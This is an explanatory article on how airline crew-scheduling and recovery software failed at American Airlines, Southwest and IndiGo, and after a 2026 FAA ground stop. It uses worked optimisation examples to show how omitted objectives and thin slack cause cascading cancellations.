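# Automated reallocation systems in transport and the side effects they were never told about

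## What automated reallocation systems are told, and what they are not

Automated reallocation systems are programs that airlines, railways and ride-hailing firms use to assign crews, vehicles and seats, to set prices, and to revise all of these when circumstances change. They come from operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with planning under limits. A typical system takes in a description of the current situation, a set of rules, and a quantity to minimize or maximize, usually cost or revenue. It then searches for the assignment that scores best within the rules. Anything missing from these inputs has no influence on the result, so a plan that scores well can still harm passengers, staff or the company that runs the software.

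American Airlines' pilot scheduling failed twice in much the same way, in November 2017 and in July 2022.

### Two failures at American Airlines

Pilots at American bid each month for the trips they want to fly, and senior pilots get their choice first. Adam Levine-Weinberg, in a December 2017 analysis on Fox Business, wrote that such software reconciles the pilots' preferences with the airline's staffing needs, so that every flight has a crew and enough reserve crews remain to deal with delays and illness. Pilots could also ask to drop a trip they already had. According to the Associated Press report in the Jamaica Observer (2017), the airline would normally deny such a request if no other pilot was available, especially in a busy travel period.

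On 24 November 2017 that refusal stopped working. *American, Pilots Agree on Solution to Staff December Flights* (Schlangenstein, 2017) reports that a processing error made the system show ample staffing on flights that did not have it, which let pilots drop December trips that nobody else was free to fly. According to Levine-Weinberg, the airline later blamed a clerical error that had mislabelled tens of thousands of late-December flights in the app pilots use to adjust their schedules.

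The Allied Pilots Association, the union for American's 15,000 pilots, estimated that more than 15,000 flights between 17 and 31 December lacked a captain, a first officer or both. American declined to give its own figure, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Glitch leaves American short pilots for thousands of flights* (2017). The airline was operating about 6,700 flights a day, so the union's estimate is roughly one flight in seven for the period. It may be somewhat high: Skift's *American Airlines Potential Holiday Pilot Shortage, Explained* (2017) reported that the union wrote only of "thousands" in its note to pilots.

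American first offered 150% of normal hourly pay to pilots who picked up the open flights, which it said was the most the labour contract allowed, and planned to fill other gaps with reserve pilots. The union filed a grievance, saying management had imposed a solution without consulting it. The two sides settled a week after the error and raised the rate to 200%. *American Airlines' Pilot Scheduling Snafu Could Cost $10 Million* (Wiener-Bronner, 2017) takes its figure from a JPMorgan analyst, who assumed that pilots on double pay would fly about 1,500 flights. Both sides said that no flights would be cancelled.

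Ten million dollars is a small sum for an airline of American's size, but the error might have done more harm if the airline had not had more than three weeks' notice and happened to have more reserve pilots than in an ordinary month. Ryanair mismanaged its pilots' holidays that same autumn and announced more than 20,000 cancellations.

American's pilots use an online platform to add, drop and swap trips after the monthly schedule is out. In the 2022 failure, it let them drop thousands of July trips overnight at the start of the Independence Day weekend. *American Airlines pilots will get paid triple because of a computer error* (Mui, 2022) reported the union's count of 12,075 flights that would have lacked a captain, a first officer or both. One Mile at a Time's *American Airlines' Pilot Scheduling Glitch Fiasco* put the total at about 37,000 flying hours, which it calculated was equivalent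 to more than 450 pilots each dropping a full month's work.

The airline said only that the platform had processed certain trades "when it shouldn't have been permitted". This means a check failed, but the airline didn't say which one or why. Two aviation blogs, One Mile at a Time and View from the Wing (in *American Airlines May Have Further Sabotaged Their Operation With One Scheduling Mistake*), wrote that American had been trying to restrict trading for the busy month and had loosened it by accident, but neither quotes the airline as confirming this.

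This time, before offering any money, American put most of the trips back on the schedules of the pilots who had dropped them, within hours. The union replied that the contract didn't allow this and told pilots to enjoy their time off. Days of negotiation followed, with the chief executive on the phone through the holiday. To resolve an error that had lasted one night, American agreed to triple pay for the affected trips (normal pay plus a 200% premium) and, as Fox Business' *American Airlines offers pilots triple pay after company caused scheduling 'fiasco'* reported, a permanent double rate for peak holidays, including Christmas and Thanksgiving.

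### How people specify such a system

Whoever sets up a reallocation system has to supply four things. The *decisions* are the choices open to the program, such as whether to approve each request to drop a trip. The *objective* is the quantity the program should maximize or minimize. The *constraints* are conditions that every solution must satisfy. The *data* describe who is where, who is free, and which flights exist. The program uses the data, along with rules for working out what happens next, to build its *world model*, an internal description of the current state and of what each action would lead to.

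American's 2017 failure fits this scheme fairly well. The decision was to approve or refuse each drop. The objective, roughly, was to give pilots what they asked for in order of seniority. The constraint was that enough pilots had to remain. Suppose that s is the number of spare pilots on some day and m is the minimum the airline wants to keep. The press accounts imply a rule of about this shape:

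> approve a drop only if s − 1 ≥ m

Suppose an airline must keep at least 40 spare pilots and has exactly 40. The program should refuse the next request to drop a trip. But if the data wrongly show 90 spare pilots, the program will follow its rule and approve 50 more drops, which will use up the whole reserve and leave the airline ten pilots short. According to Schlangenstein, this is roughly what happened. The program had the constraint but checked it against wrong data.

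Most of the systems that assign crews solve a larger problem, whose standard form is easy to write down. Planners begin with a list of possible *duties*, each of which is a sequence of flights that one crew could legally work in a day. The program picks from the list:

> minimise c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ
>
> subject to aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ = 1 for every flight i,
>
> with each xⱼ equal to 0 or 1

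Here xⱼ is 1 if the airline uses duty j and 0 otherwise, cⱼ is the cost of that duty, and aᵢⱼ is 1 if duty j includes flight i. The top line is the objective, total cost. The line below it requires exactly one crew on every flight. Real versions add more constraints, such as that no crew works two duties at once.

Take three flights and two crews. Flight 1 leaves the airline's base at 08:00 and lands at 10:00. Flight 2 comes back, from 10:45 to 12:45. Flight 3 leaves the base at 13:30, on another aircraft, and lands at 15:30. A crew needs 30 minutes between flights. Crew 1 reports at 07:30 and may work until 16:00. Crew 2 can start at noon, so it can fly only flight 3. Calling in a crew costs $400, and each flight it works costs $200 more. Three duties are worth listing:

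| Duty | Crew | Flights | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | $1,000 |
| Q | 1 | 1 and 2 | $800 |
| R | 2 | 3 | $600 |

The program minimises 1,000p + 800q + 600r, where p, q and r are each 0 or 1. Flights 1 and 2 both require p + q = 1, and flight 3 requires p + r = 1. Only two plans satisfy these constraints: P alone, for $1,000, or Q and R together, for $1,400. The program picks P, and crew 2 stays at home.

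Suppose fog delays flight 1 and it lands at 11:30, 90 minutes late. Crew 1 can leave on flight 2 at noon and be back at 14:00. It could not take flight 3 until 14:30 and would land at 16:30, half an hour past the crew's legal limit. Nobody has called in crew 2, so the airline cancels flight 3. Under the more expensive plan, flight 3 would have left on time.

*Slack* is spare crew, time, seats or vehicles that go unused on a normal day and can absorb a disruption. Plan P has only 15 spare minutes at each connection and 30 at the end of the day. The extra $400 would have bought much more. A *cascade* is a disruption in which fixing one assignment, or failing to fix it, breaks others. The fog that cancels an afternoon flight from a different aircraft stand is a very small example. The stranded passengers are a *side effect*, a consequence of the program's choice that is not included in its objective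 or constraints.

If a cancellation costs the airline $20,000 and fog like this comes on a fraction f of days, plan P costs an average of 1,000 + 20,000f dollars a day, which is more than $1,400 when f exceeds 1 in 50. So the cheap plan may well be right at a sunny airport and wrong at a foggy one, but the program as written would choose it at both. The $20,000 also covers only the airline's own loss, so the calculation leaves out harm to passengers, such as missing a funeral, unless somebody adds it.

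Reserve pilots are spare capacity. Skift describes them as crews with no trip of their own who often wait at or near the airport to step in when a colleague calls in sick. Using them to fill the gaps in the December 2017 schedule would have left the airline with no reserves for other disruptions. Levine-Weinberg judged on Fox Business that this would have made recovery from bad weather extremely difficult.

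### Four jobs that recur

The same scheme of decisions, objective, constraints and data covers four jobs in transport.

| Job | What the system decides | Usual objective | Usual constraints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning crew duties | Who works which flights or trains, weeks ahead | Lowest crew cost | A crew for every departure; legal limits on work and rest |
| Repairing schedules | Which crews and vehicles to move, and which services to delay or cancel | Lowest cost of delay, cancellation and change | The same limits, starting from where everyone is now |
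| Selling seats | How many seats to offer at each fare | Highest expected revenue | Capacity, often with an allowance for passengers who fail to appear |
| Pricing rides | The price of a trip in each area, minute by minute | Revenue, or a balance between riders and drivers | Price caps, where a firm or a law sets them |

A *recovery system* is software that repairs a schedule after a disruption. It depends more than a planning program does on an accurate model of the world, since it needs current data on where each crew is and how many hours each has left. Selling seats is called *revenue management* and relies on demand forecasts, as ride pricing largely does. A forecast can be wrong even when the program has no fault.

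Planning and repair can overlap. After a planning mistake at American, John Cox, an airline consultant and former pilot, told Bloomberg in 2017 that the airline would have to rebuild its staffing much as airlines do after major weather disruptions, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. American had weeks to do this, rather than hours.

### Bugs and incomplete questions

An obvious objection to treating American's failures as examples of a deeper problem is that they were bugs, meaning that the program did not do what its makers had specified. The airline conceded as much in 2022, when it said that the trades should not have gone through. It already knew that its flights needed pilots. On this view, the bugs had to be found and fixed, which requires no new theory of objectives.

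The program in the three-flight example has no bug. Its data and arithmetic were correct, and plan P is the cheapest way to cover three flights. But the people who specified the problem left out the fog. More thorough testing would not help, because the program would pass every test that compared it with its specification. Somebody has to notice the omission and restate the problem, which is much harder to do before the first foggy day.

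Real failures tend to mix the two, and American's do as well once we look past the first error. Putting the dropped trips back in July 2022 was a sound way to get a pilot into every cockpit, but it didn't account for the contract or the pilots' goodwill, which turned out to be the expensive part. Scale also mattered, because a reserve pilot can cover one wrongly approved drop, but 37,000 hours of them in a night is a crisis. A limit on the total number of drops, or an alarm when the total became unusual, would have contained the damage whatever the bug was. None of the accounts of either year mentions such a limit or alarm.

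Research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what their designers intend, has produced two general proposals for dealing with objectives that leave something out. An *impact measure* is a penalty, added to the objective, for changing the world more than the task requires. A *conservative agent* stays near behaviour already known to be safe, or asks a person, when its objective may be wrong or incomplete. Both are meant for omissions that nobody has yet noticed, which makes them interesting to airlines and railways. Which of transport companies' past failures would these methods have caught, which would they have missed, and what drawbacks would they have had on days when nothing went wrong?

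## How Southwest Airlines lost track of its crews in December 2022

Southwest Airlines' crew software failed in December 2022 on data that had been right a day or so earlier. American's scheduling program in 2017 had checked a sensible rule against data that were wrong from the start. At Southwest, a winter storm moved crews out of place faster than the airline could record it. By Christmas the airline had aircraft ready to leave and pilots ready to fly them, but no quick way of matching them. It cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023).

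### From the storm to the reset

Southwest normally prepares for a big storm by cancelling flights in batches, well before departure. Andrew Watterson, its chief operating officer, told a Senate committee in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2023) how that plan failed. The weather was worse than forecast. At Denver and Chicago Midway, the airline had too little de-icing equipment, and extreme cold affected jet bridges and the fuel in ground vehicles. Southwest cancelled almost all its flights at Denver, its largest station, from the evening of 21 December to the morning of 23 December. It also cancelled nearly all its flights at Midway, its second largest, from midday on 22 December to the end of 23 December.

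A quarter of Southwest's crews start and finish work at those two airports. Crews generally fly a three-day sequence of flights, called a *pairing*. A crew that loses its first flight can't begin the pairing, which leaves flights in other cities over the next two days without a crew. Schedulers filled what gaps they could with reassigned crews and with reserves from other bases.

Then the storm moved east. Watterson testified that communication deteriorated between the control centre, the airports and the crew schedulers, and that the airline began cancelling flights a few at a time, close to departure. Casey Murray (2023), president of the Southwest Airlines Pilots Association, said in written testimony to the same hearing that by 22 December the schedulers had already planned the next day around delays, duty limits and rest, and that the late cancellations forced them to start again.

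Murray also said that managers used up reserve pilots before offering flights to overtime volunteers, because doing so was cheaper. They reversed that order on 23 December, after the reserves had run out.

Southwest's scheduling systems assigned crews wrongly or lost track of them. Schedulers then had to trace crews by hand, which lengthened the phone queues, and crews calling for new assignments spent hours on hold. Over the Christmas weekend, the schedulers told flight dispatchers that they could not handle any more inquiries. The hotel booking system also could not keep up, so some crews, who could not fly again without rest, competed with stranded passengers for rooms.

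On the night of 26 December, Watterson told employees that the airline had aircraft available but its technology could not match crews to them. Schedulers were matching them with pencil and paper. According to Southwest Airlines' *Final Summary and Action Plan* (2023), the airline decided that day to cut its schedule from a holiday peak of about 4,000 departures a day to about 1,500, and to spend three days putting people and aircraft back where they belonged. By the union's count, Southwest flew 517 aircraft empty during the disruption, many on routes where it had just cancelled passengers' flights. The full schedule resumed on 30 December.

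### The bill

Southwest Airlines reported in its fourth-quarter results for 2022 that the disruption cost it about $800 million before tax, with $410 million in lost revenue and $390 million in extra costs. The airline expected to lose another $300 million to $350 million of revenue in early 2023 as customers stayed away. It counted 16,700 cancellations, but only through 31 December, which may be why the department's count is a little higher.

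The U.S. Department of Transportation's $140 million penalty against Southwest was 30 times larger than any it had previously imposed for consumer protection violations. The department credited the airline with $33 million for frequent-flyer points it had already given to passengers, and with $72 million for setting up a $90 million voucher scheme for future delays. That left $35 million for the Treasury. Southwest had paid $24 million of this by December 2025, when the department's *Consent Order* (2025) waived the remaining $11 million because the airline had spent $112.4 million on its control centre, partly on software for aircraft and crew recovery.

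The penalty was for busy phone lines, missing notifications and slow refunds, none of which caused the cancellations. The department also investigated whether Southwest had sold a schedule it could not realistically fly, but closed that inquiry without a finding. Fortune (2023) reported that Southwest disputed many of the customer service findings and said it had signed only to settle the matter.

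To justify the waiver, the department cited Southwest's rise in the rankings of the ten largest US airlines between 2022 and the first nine months of 2025, from sixth to third for punctuality and from eighth to third for completing its flights. This is encouraging, but a nine-month ranking is weak evidence of how the airline would perform in another storm like the one in December 2022.

### Two programs, one of which could not look back

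Southwest used one program to reschedule aircraft and another to reschedule crews. The first, which employees call the Baker, finds new routes for aircraft and passengers after delays and cancellations, but according to Murray it takes little account of crews. The second, SkySolver, a GE product that several airlines use, worked out separate solutions for pilots and flight attendants, and these could conflict with the Baker's plan. A change that looked good for aircraft and passengers could therefore break crew schedules, which SkySolver and the schedulers then had to repair.

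Watterson explained SkySolver's weakness to investors in a January 2023 earnings call, which MarketBeat transcribed. The program repaired individual crew members' schedules and found crews for uncovered flights by reassigning people and calling on reserves. But it could not repair a person's schedule once their next assignment was due to begin, and without up-to-date schedules, it could not reassign people to the flights that needed them.

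For example, a first officer might be due to fly from Denver to Phoenix on Thursday evening, sleep there, and leave for Oakland at 07:00 on Friday. The airline cancels the Thursday flight, so she stays in Denver. If a scheduler reaches her case at 05:00, the program can find a reserve for the Oakland flight and assign her other work from Denver. By 09:00 it is too late to do this, because the flight's departure time has passed with no first officer there. Her record still shows her in Oakland, so any plan based on it will assign her to flights she cannot reach. Somebody then has to locate her by phone and rebuild her schedule by hand, which delays the next case.

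The program's model of the airline's operations therefore depended on people finishing their work on time. On an ordinary day they did, and Watterson said the automation worked very well. Chief executive Bob Jordan later told Axios that the technology had ended up solving problems that were already in the past.

### When a backlog stops shrinking

Some simple arithmetic shows how such a system can go from coping to collapse. Let a be the number of crew changes that arrive each hour, c the number of repairs that schedulers can attempt each hour, and r the share of those repairs that fail and return to the queue. Each hour the backlog grows by

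> a − c(1 − r)

and shrinks if this is negative. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose 60 changes arrive each hour and the schedulers can attempt 100 repairs. If one repair in ten fails, they clear 90 for good and the backlog falls by 30 an hour. If half fail, they clear only 50, and the backlog rises by 10 an hour, although they are working just as hard and no more changes are arriving than before. The break-even point is r = 1 − a/c, which here is 40%.

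At Southwest, r could not stay fixed, because the longer a repair waited, the more likely it was to come after the crew member's next assignment had begun. Suppose the failure rate rises by five percentage points for every hour of waiting, and a backlog of 100 changes means a one-hour wait.

| Backlog | Wait | Repairs that fail | Cleared for good, per hour | Growth per hour with 60 new changes | Growth per hour with 20 new changes |
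| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 2 hours | 10% | 90 | −30 | −70 |
| 600 | 6 hours | 30% | 70 | −10 | −50 |
| 800 | 8 hours | 40% | 60 | 0 | −40 |
| 1,000 | 10 hours | 50% | 50 | +10 | −30 |
| 1,600 | 16 hours | 80% | 20 | +40 | 0 |

When 60 new changes arrive each hour, the schedulers can clear a backlog below 800, but a backlog above 800 grows without limit. If a storm raises arrivals to 200 an hour and the queue starts empty, the backlog reaches about 700 after six hours. If the storm ends then, the schedulers catch up in nearly two days. If it lasts eight hours, the backlog reaches about 980 and keeps growing after the weather clears. The backlog passes 800 after about six and three-quarter hours, with no distinct event to warn anyone.

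Southwest's reset corresponds to the last column. If flying a third of the schedule produces a third of the new changes, arrivals drop to 20 an hour and the tipping point rises to 1,600. After the eight-hour storm, managers would have a little over a day to make that cut before the backlog grew too large for even that to work. On the first day, a smaller cut would have been enough.

This example makes the reset look better than it was in one way, because cancelling thousands of flights also disrupts crew schedules. Murray complained that Southwest cancelled every flight it thought had no crew, although very few of them actually lacked an assigned captain and first officer, and that this separated even more crews from their aircraft. The reset still worked, probably because the airline cancelled the flights in advance and all at once.

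Southwest's later measures change different variables in the formula. Trained volunteers who can join the crew schedulers in an emergency raise c. An upgrade to the crew software, for working through a backlog of broken schedules, lowers r. A dashboard with agreed thresholds for escalation should help managers reduce a earlier.

### How the route network spreads trouble

A hub airline sends most of its aircraft and crews out from one large airport and back again. If it cancels a round trip to one city, the crew and aircraft are still at the hub, where their next flight leaves and spares are likely to be available. Southwest flies *point to point*, with aircraft moving through a string of cities. Suppose an aircraft is due to fly from Denver to Albuquerque, San Diego and then Sacramento, with a fresh crew taking over in San Diego. If snow in Denver stops the first flight, the crew and passengers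 in San Diego have no aircraft, even though the weather there is clear. Bringing one in from another city would let them fly but disrupt that city's passengers.

Closing a hub stops most of a hub airline's flights, but when the hub reopens, much of what the airline needs is already there or one flight away. After a storm, a point-to-point airline has crews and aircraft scattered over dozens of cities, and it needs to know where all of them are.

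Outside experts told Denver7 that the point-to-point model and antiquated software had contributed to the failure. Southwest and its pilots' union both rejected the criticism of the point-to-point model. Watterson said on the earnings call that the aircraft routings were never an unsolvable problem. Murray wrote that the business model was not to blame and that passengers liked it.

Both had reasons to defend a network they depend on, but some evidence supports them. Southwest flew the same kind of network through several Denver snowstorms in January 2023 and still ranked third of ten airlines for punctuality that month. The network explains why a storm in two cities disrupted so many others, but not why the airline needed more than a week to recover.

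### Management's explanation and the union's

Jordan told investors that Southwest's processes and technology had "generally worked as designed" until an overwhelming volume of late cancellations put the schedulers behind. When an analyst on the same call asked about underinvestment, Watterson said the gap in the software existed because no other airline using it had asked for a solution (Equibles, *Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). At the Senate hearing, Watterson called poor winter resilience the root cause, by which he meant things like de-icing trucks and pads, but he conceded that other airlines had handled the same weather (U.S. Senate Commerce Committee transcript).

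Murray instead blamed the way Southwest used the software, writing that other airlines had used it during the storm without trouble. He said Southwest had outdated scheduling practices and a patchwork of systems that could not cope with mass cancellations at short notice. The union had been warning the company about this since 2014. In October 2021, thunderstorms in Florida set off a smaller failure of the same kind, which led to over 2,200 cancellations and cost $75 million. On 7 November 2022, Murray said on a podcast that Southwest was one thunderstorm away from a complete meltdown.

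Southwest and the pilots' union each had an interest in how the failure was explained. The airline was facing a federal investigation, and one of its vice presidents had blamed the early trouble partly on pilots calling in sick. Even so, both accounts describe late cancellations coming faster than crew schedules could be repaired, and neither attributes the failure to a shortage of crew. Southwest's review found that the airline was fully staffed, and the union counted between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day travelling as passengers to reach their next assignment. The Indian airline IndiGo had a different problem three years later, when its roster had no spare crew.

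The volume of changes that overwhelmed the schedulers does seem to have been extraordinary, but Southwest was partly responsible for it, which weakens the volume as a defence. Watterson testified that poor communication inside the company was one reason the cancellations came late and piecemeal. The Air Current's *Southwest Airlines and the anatomy of an IT meltdown* (2023) also quotes an internal message of 27 December in which the head of crew scheduling wrote that the airline had long known the limits of its tools. Southwest had spent 2022 exploring replacements.

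The union's comparison with other airlines is good evidence that the software alone did not cause the collapse, but weaker evidence of what did. The other airlines using the software may have had better practices, or they may never have had a backlog large enough to need the function it lacked. Watterson's remark that nobody had asked for that function is consistent with both explanations.

He told the senators that the fix would go live the next day, 10 February 2023, about seven weeks after the storm began. The gap was therefore not very hard to close once somebody had described it. Jordan was probably right that the software worked as designed, but the design relied on schedulers always finishing a repair before the next assignment began. Until that December, they had done so often enough that nobody insisted on changing the design.

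### The ground stop of November 2026

On Friday 13 November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the United States after a telecommunications fault disrupted radio and radar. It was the longest nationwide stop in 25 years (Newsday, *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to dig out*, 2026). The FAA lifted the stop in under five hours, but it tested every airline's ability to recover at the same time. FlightAware counted 9,201 cancellations on Friday, 6,698 on Saturday and at least 1,956 on Sunday by evening, nearly 18,000 in all (Lin, *'Walkie-talkie and paper just doesn't cut it anymore'*, 2026).

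Almost half of those cancellations came on Saturday and Sunday, when the airspace was open. In *FAA Ground Stop*, Cartwright (2026) attributed the weekend's problems to the stop's disruption of aircraft and crew schedules. But the daily total fell by about a quarter and then by about 70%, so the backlog was shrinking. Southwest's backlog had grown after the worst of the weather in Denver and Chicago was over.

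The airlines had an easier problem in 2026, with one short interruption and no ice on the equipment. They also seem to have cancelled early. By 08:30 on Saturday they had cancelled 3,262 of that day's US departures, according to data from the firm Cirium in Airways' *U.S. Flight Disruption Continues After FAA Lifts Ground Stop*. FlightAware's totals don't separate flights that lacked a crew from flights that lacked an aircraft, so they can't show how well the crew software performed.

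Javier Vidal, whose company Moonware sells software for coordinating ground operations, told Lin that much of recovery still relies on radios, spreadsheets and manual communication. He said airlines typically assign ground workers by scheduled arrival times, which rarely match the real ones. He has a product to sell, but the weakness he describes is close to the one that disrupted Southwest. Airways' *The Software Behind Airline Recovery*, from the month before the stop, describes a related difficulty. Aircraft, crew, flight-planning and ground teams each have to check a compatible version of the recovery plan. If the proposed crew can't legally fly it, the aircraft controllers have to reconsider, and conditions can change while they do.

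Officials expected airline schedules to recover fully by the end of Sunday (Scripps News, *FAA says air travel is safe as airlines clear backlog*, 2026). On Monday morning, Friday's ground stop was still disrupting flights in North Texas, and Dallas Fort Worth, a large hub, had more cancellations than any other airport in the country (Marocco, Muzinga and Castillo, *DFW Airport leads nation in cancellations as Friday's ground stop fallout continues*, 2026).

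## How IndiGo's tight crew rosters failed in December 2025

Southwest had enough crews in December 2022 but lost track of them. IndiGo, India's largest airline, ran short of pilots who could legally fly its schedule under rules that the regulator had announced almost two years earlier. From 3 to 5 December 2025 it cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, stranding more than 300,000 passengers, according to News On AIR's *DGCA imposes over Rs 22 crore fine on IndiGo Airlines* (2026).

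### The new limits on duty

India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), announced the rules in January 2024 to reduce pilot fatigue. They raised weekly rest from 36 hours to 48, as NDTV reported, and extended the official night by an hour, to run from midnight to 06:00. They also cut the cap on landings during night operations from six to two. Duties that reached into the night were limited to eight hours of flying and ten hours in total, according to the regulator's statement on Manupatra. The rules also restrict duties on consecutive nights, so an airline can't make up for the lower cap by sending the same pilots out every night. British rules are looser on consecutive nights, when the UK CAA's *CS FTL.1.205 Flight duty period (FDP)* allows four flights per duty.

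Airlines objected, and the regulator suspended the rules. They became mandatory only after pilots' associations went to court, according to Asia News Network's *IndiGo crisis reveals why India's new air safety rules are vital*. Bar and Bench's *Indigo crisis puts pilot fatigue regulations back in spotlight* reports that a judge closed a decade-old case in April 2025 after recording the government's commitment to bring in 15 clauses by 1 July and the other seven by 1 November. An order of the Delhi High Court (2025) bound the regulator to its timetable. IBTimes India's *Despite 'War Rooms' Delhi airport chaos continues, over 90 flights delayed* explains that the seven November clauses dealt with night duty. IndiGo thus had about 22 months' warning of the night rules and almost seven months' notice of a firm date.

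### What a lower cap does to a night schedule

Suppose an airline makes L landings each night, a crew makes k of them in one duty, and a captain can work n night duties a week. The schedule needs L/k crews a night, so

> captains needed = (L ÷ k) × (7 ÷ n)

and it needs as many first officers again. If every crew had flown up to the old cap, cutting k from six to two would triple the requirement. Few crews can have fitted six landings into a night, so the invented figures below start from three. Each row adds one change to the row above.

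| Change | Landings per night (L) | Landings per crew (k) | Night duties per week (n) | Crews per night | Captains needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old rules | 240 | 3 | 4 | 80 | 140 |
| Cap of two landings | 240 | 2 | 4 | 120 | 210 |
| Night lasts until 06:00 | 270 | 2 | 4 | 135 | 237 |
| Fewer night duties a week | 270 | 2 | 3 | 135 | 315 |

The timetable is the same in every row, but its night flights require more than twice as many captains in the last row as in the first.

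The effect on the whole airline is much smaller, because most flights are in the daytime. If night work occupies a tenth of the captains and then needs 50% more of them, the airline needs 5% more captains in total. An airline with 5% to spare could cover the increase. IndiGo's crew buffer in December was zero, according to Business Today's *DGCA exemption for IndiGo on ‘pilot rest periods’ ends today* (2026), which cites the Hindustan Times.

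### From scattered cancellations to a collapse

*How Air India managed to escape crisis* (Lalitha, 2025) reported that IndiGo cancelled 1,232 flights in November. Crew shortages and duty limits accounted for 755 of them, or about 25 a day out of roughly 2,300 flights, too few for most passengers to notice.

Only 35% of IndiGo's flights ran on time on Tuesday 2 December, and only 19.7% on Wednesday, according to Onmanorama's *DGCA withdraws weekly rest rule for pilots as IndiGo cancellations spiral* (2025). On Thursday the airline admitted to the regulator that inadequate planning for the second phase of the rules had largely caused the disruption. On Friday it operated 706 flights, the civil aviation minister told parliament (Naidu, 2025, *Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo*). From Wednesday through Friday, IndiGo cancelled more than a third of its normal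 schedule.

A shortage of a few per cent would not ground a third of an airline's flights by itself. The disruption most likely cascaded because crews were close to their legal limits and there were no reserves to replace them.

On 5 December the regulator withdrew a rule that barred airlines from counting a pilot's leave as weekly rest. The next day it approved two exemptions for IndiGo, which ended after 10 February 2026 (The Pioneer's *IndiGo has adequate pilots after February 10*). The regulator's lawyer later told the Delhi High Court that the only relaxation concerned night operations and that weekly rest was "non-negotiable", Asianet Newsable reported.

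IndiGo was operating more than 1,800 flights a day again by the time Naidu spoke to parliament. The regulator also cut the airline's winter schedule by 10%, according to Outlook Business' *IndiGo Flight Disruptions in Dec*. The exemptions probably helped a lot, but a smaller schedule and a few days to reposition crews would have helped too, and it's hard to separate these effects.

### What the regulator found

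The DGCA set up a four-member committee and published its findings on 17 January 2026. The committee blamed "over-optimisation of operations", inadequate preparation for the new rules, and deficiencies in software support and management oversight, according to the press note quoted in The Wire (2026).

In a further statement on 20 January, quoted in The Free Press Journal's *IndiGo Now Has Enough Pilots To Meet New Duty Norms*, the regulator described "an overriding focus on maximising utilisation of crew, aircraft, and network resources", which had thinned the buffers in the roster. The airline had designed its rosters "to operate at the limits of permissible duty periods". It relied increasingly on long duties, on flying crews as passengers to their next assignment, and on tail swaps (moving flights from one aircraft to another). According to Sharma's (2026) summary of the findings in *IndiGo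 flight disruptions*, minimal recovery margins weakened the airline's ability to recover once disruptions began to spread.

The findings describe a search for high utilisation that gave too little weight to recovery. "Over-optimisation" is a slightly odd word for this, because the program is meant to find the cheapest legal roster, and searching harder for it is not a fault.

### Why the margin disappears, and why nobody misses it

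Suppose the law allows a crew 12 hours on duty, and an airline can choose between two legal rosters. One has duties averaging 11 hours 50 minutes. The other has duties of 10 hours and needs about 18% more crews to cover the same flights. Like the program in the three-flight example, a program that minimises crew costs will pick the tighter roster, however much the two spare hours might be worth to the airline.

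On a day without delays, both rosters cover every flight, and the tight one looks better to a manager because it gets 18% more work out of each crew. A half-hour delay pushes the tight duties over the legal limit but not the looser ones. If reserve crews are available, though, the manager may notice this only as an occasional expense.

If the law cuts the maximum from 12 hours to ten, nearly all the duties in the tight roster become illegal, while every duty in the looser one remains legal. In optimisation terms, the 12-hour limit was *binding* on the tight roster, because the program had scheduled duties right up to it. Planners can look for binding limits in advance and work out how much a roster would cost if one of them changed.

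The November rules were published in advance, so IndiGo could have rerun its rostering program with them and counted the flights that had no crew. That test could have revealed the missing slack, which the daily figures did not show. Air India configured its rostering software for the new rules and complied at least two weeks before the deadline, according to Asia News Network.

### What the program chose and what people chose

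The regulator's findings support the view that IndiGo removed its margins through optimisation, but they give less detail about the software than the word "over-optimisation" suggests. "Deficiencies in system software support" could mean a planning program with the wrong settings, a program that applied the new rest rules badly, or poor tools for controllers on the day, and each would need a different fix.

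An airline with 2,300 flights a day can hardly write its rosters by hand, so a program presumably set most individual duties and how close each came to the limit. But managers were responsible for almost everything that made those duties risky, including how many pilots to employ, how large a buffer to require and how big a winter schedule to offer. A rule that kept 3% of crews in reserve would have stopped the program from assigning those crews, whatever its objective. Naidu told parliament that IndiGo had also assured the government of full compliance and confirmed that it was ready for the winter schedule.

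The penalties mostly reflect this division. IndiGo's parent company, InterGlobe Aviation, listed them in its *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2026). The regulator cautioned the chief executive for inadequate oversight and warned the chief operating officer for failing to assess the effect of the winter schedule and the new rules. It also ordered the airline to relieve the head of its operations control centre of his duties, and it warned three more managers, including the one in charge of crew planning.

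### Hiring, the regulator and the rules themselves

A pilots' federation accused IndiGo of freezing recruitment while it was supposed to be preparing. That would explain the zero buffer, but the regulator's diagnosis included "mismanagement of adequate flight crew", which suggests the main problem was how the airline used its pilots, not how many it had. By 20 January, IndiGo reported 2,400 captains against a requirement of 2,280 and 2,240 first officers against 2,050, surpluses of 5% and 9% (Mathrubhumi's *IndiGo assures stable operations after FDTL relaxations conclude*). These figures are the airline's own and come after it cut its schedule. A modest shortage made much worse by bad rostering would fit both the federation's account and the regulator's.

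India's existing minimum for crew numbers was too low to help. It requires airlines to have at least three sets of crew for each aircraft, according to Deccan Herald. With a little over 400 aircraft, IndiGo could have met it with about 1,200 captains, roughly half of what its schedule needed.

The regulator, the DGCA, had reason to be suspicious well before December, because a parliamentary committee had pressed it in August to enforce the duty rules (Republic World, 2025). Instead, it had recently relaxed them, allowing up to three landings at the start or end of the night, according to AirInsight. The ministry later ordered an inquiry into the DGCA. The regulator has since begun weekly and fortnightly checks that focus on buffers and rosters (The Pioneer's *Aviation regulator DGCA enhances monitoring of airlines to ensure compliance with norms*).

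The regulator's inquiry blamed the disruption on poor planning. The president of the Airline Pilots' Association of India alleged that it was artificial and meant to put pressure on the regulator. IndiGo did get its exemptions within days, but deliberately stranding 300,000 customers would have been very expensive for the airline.

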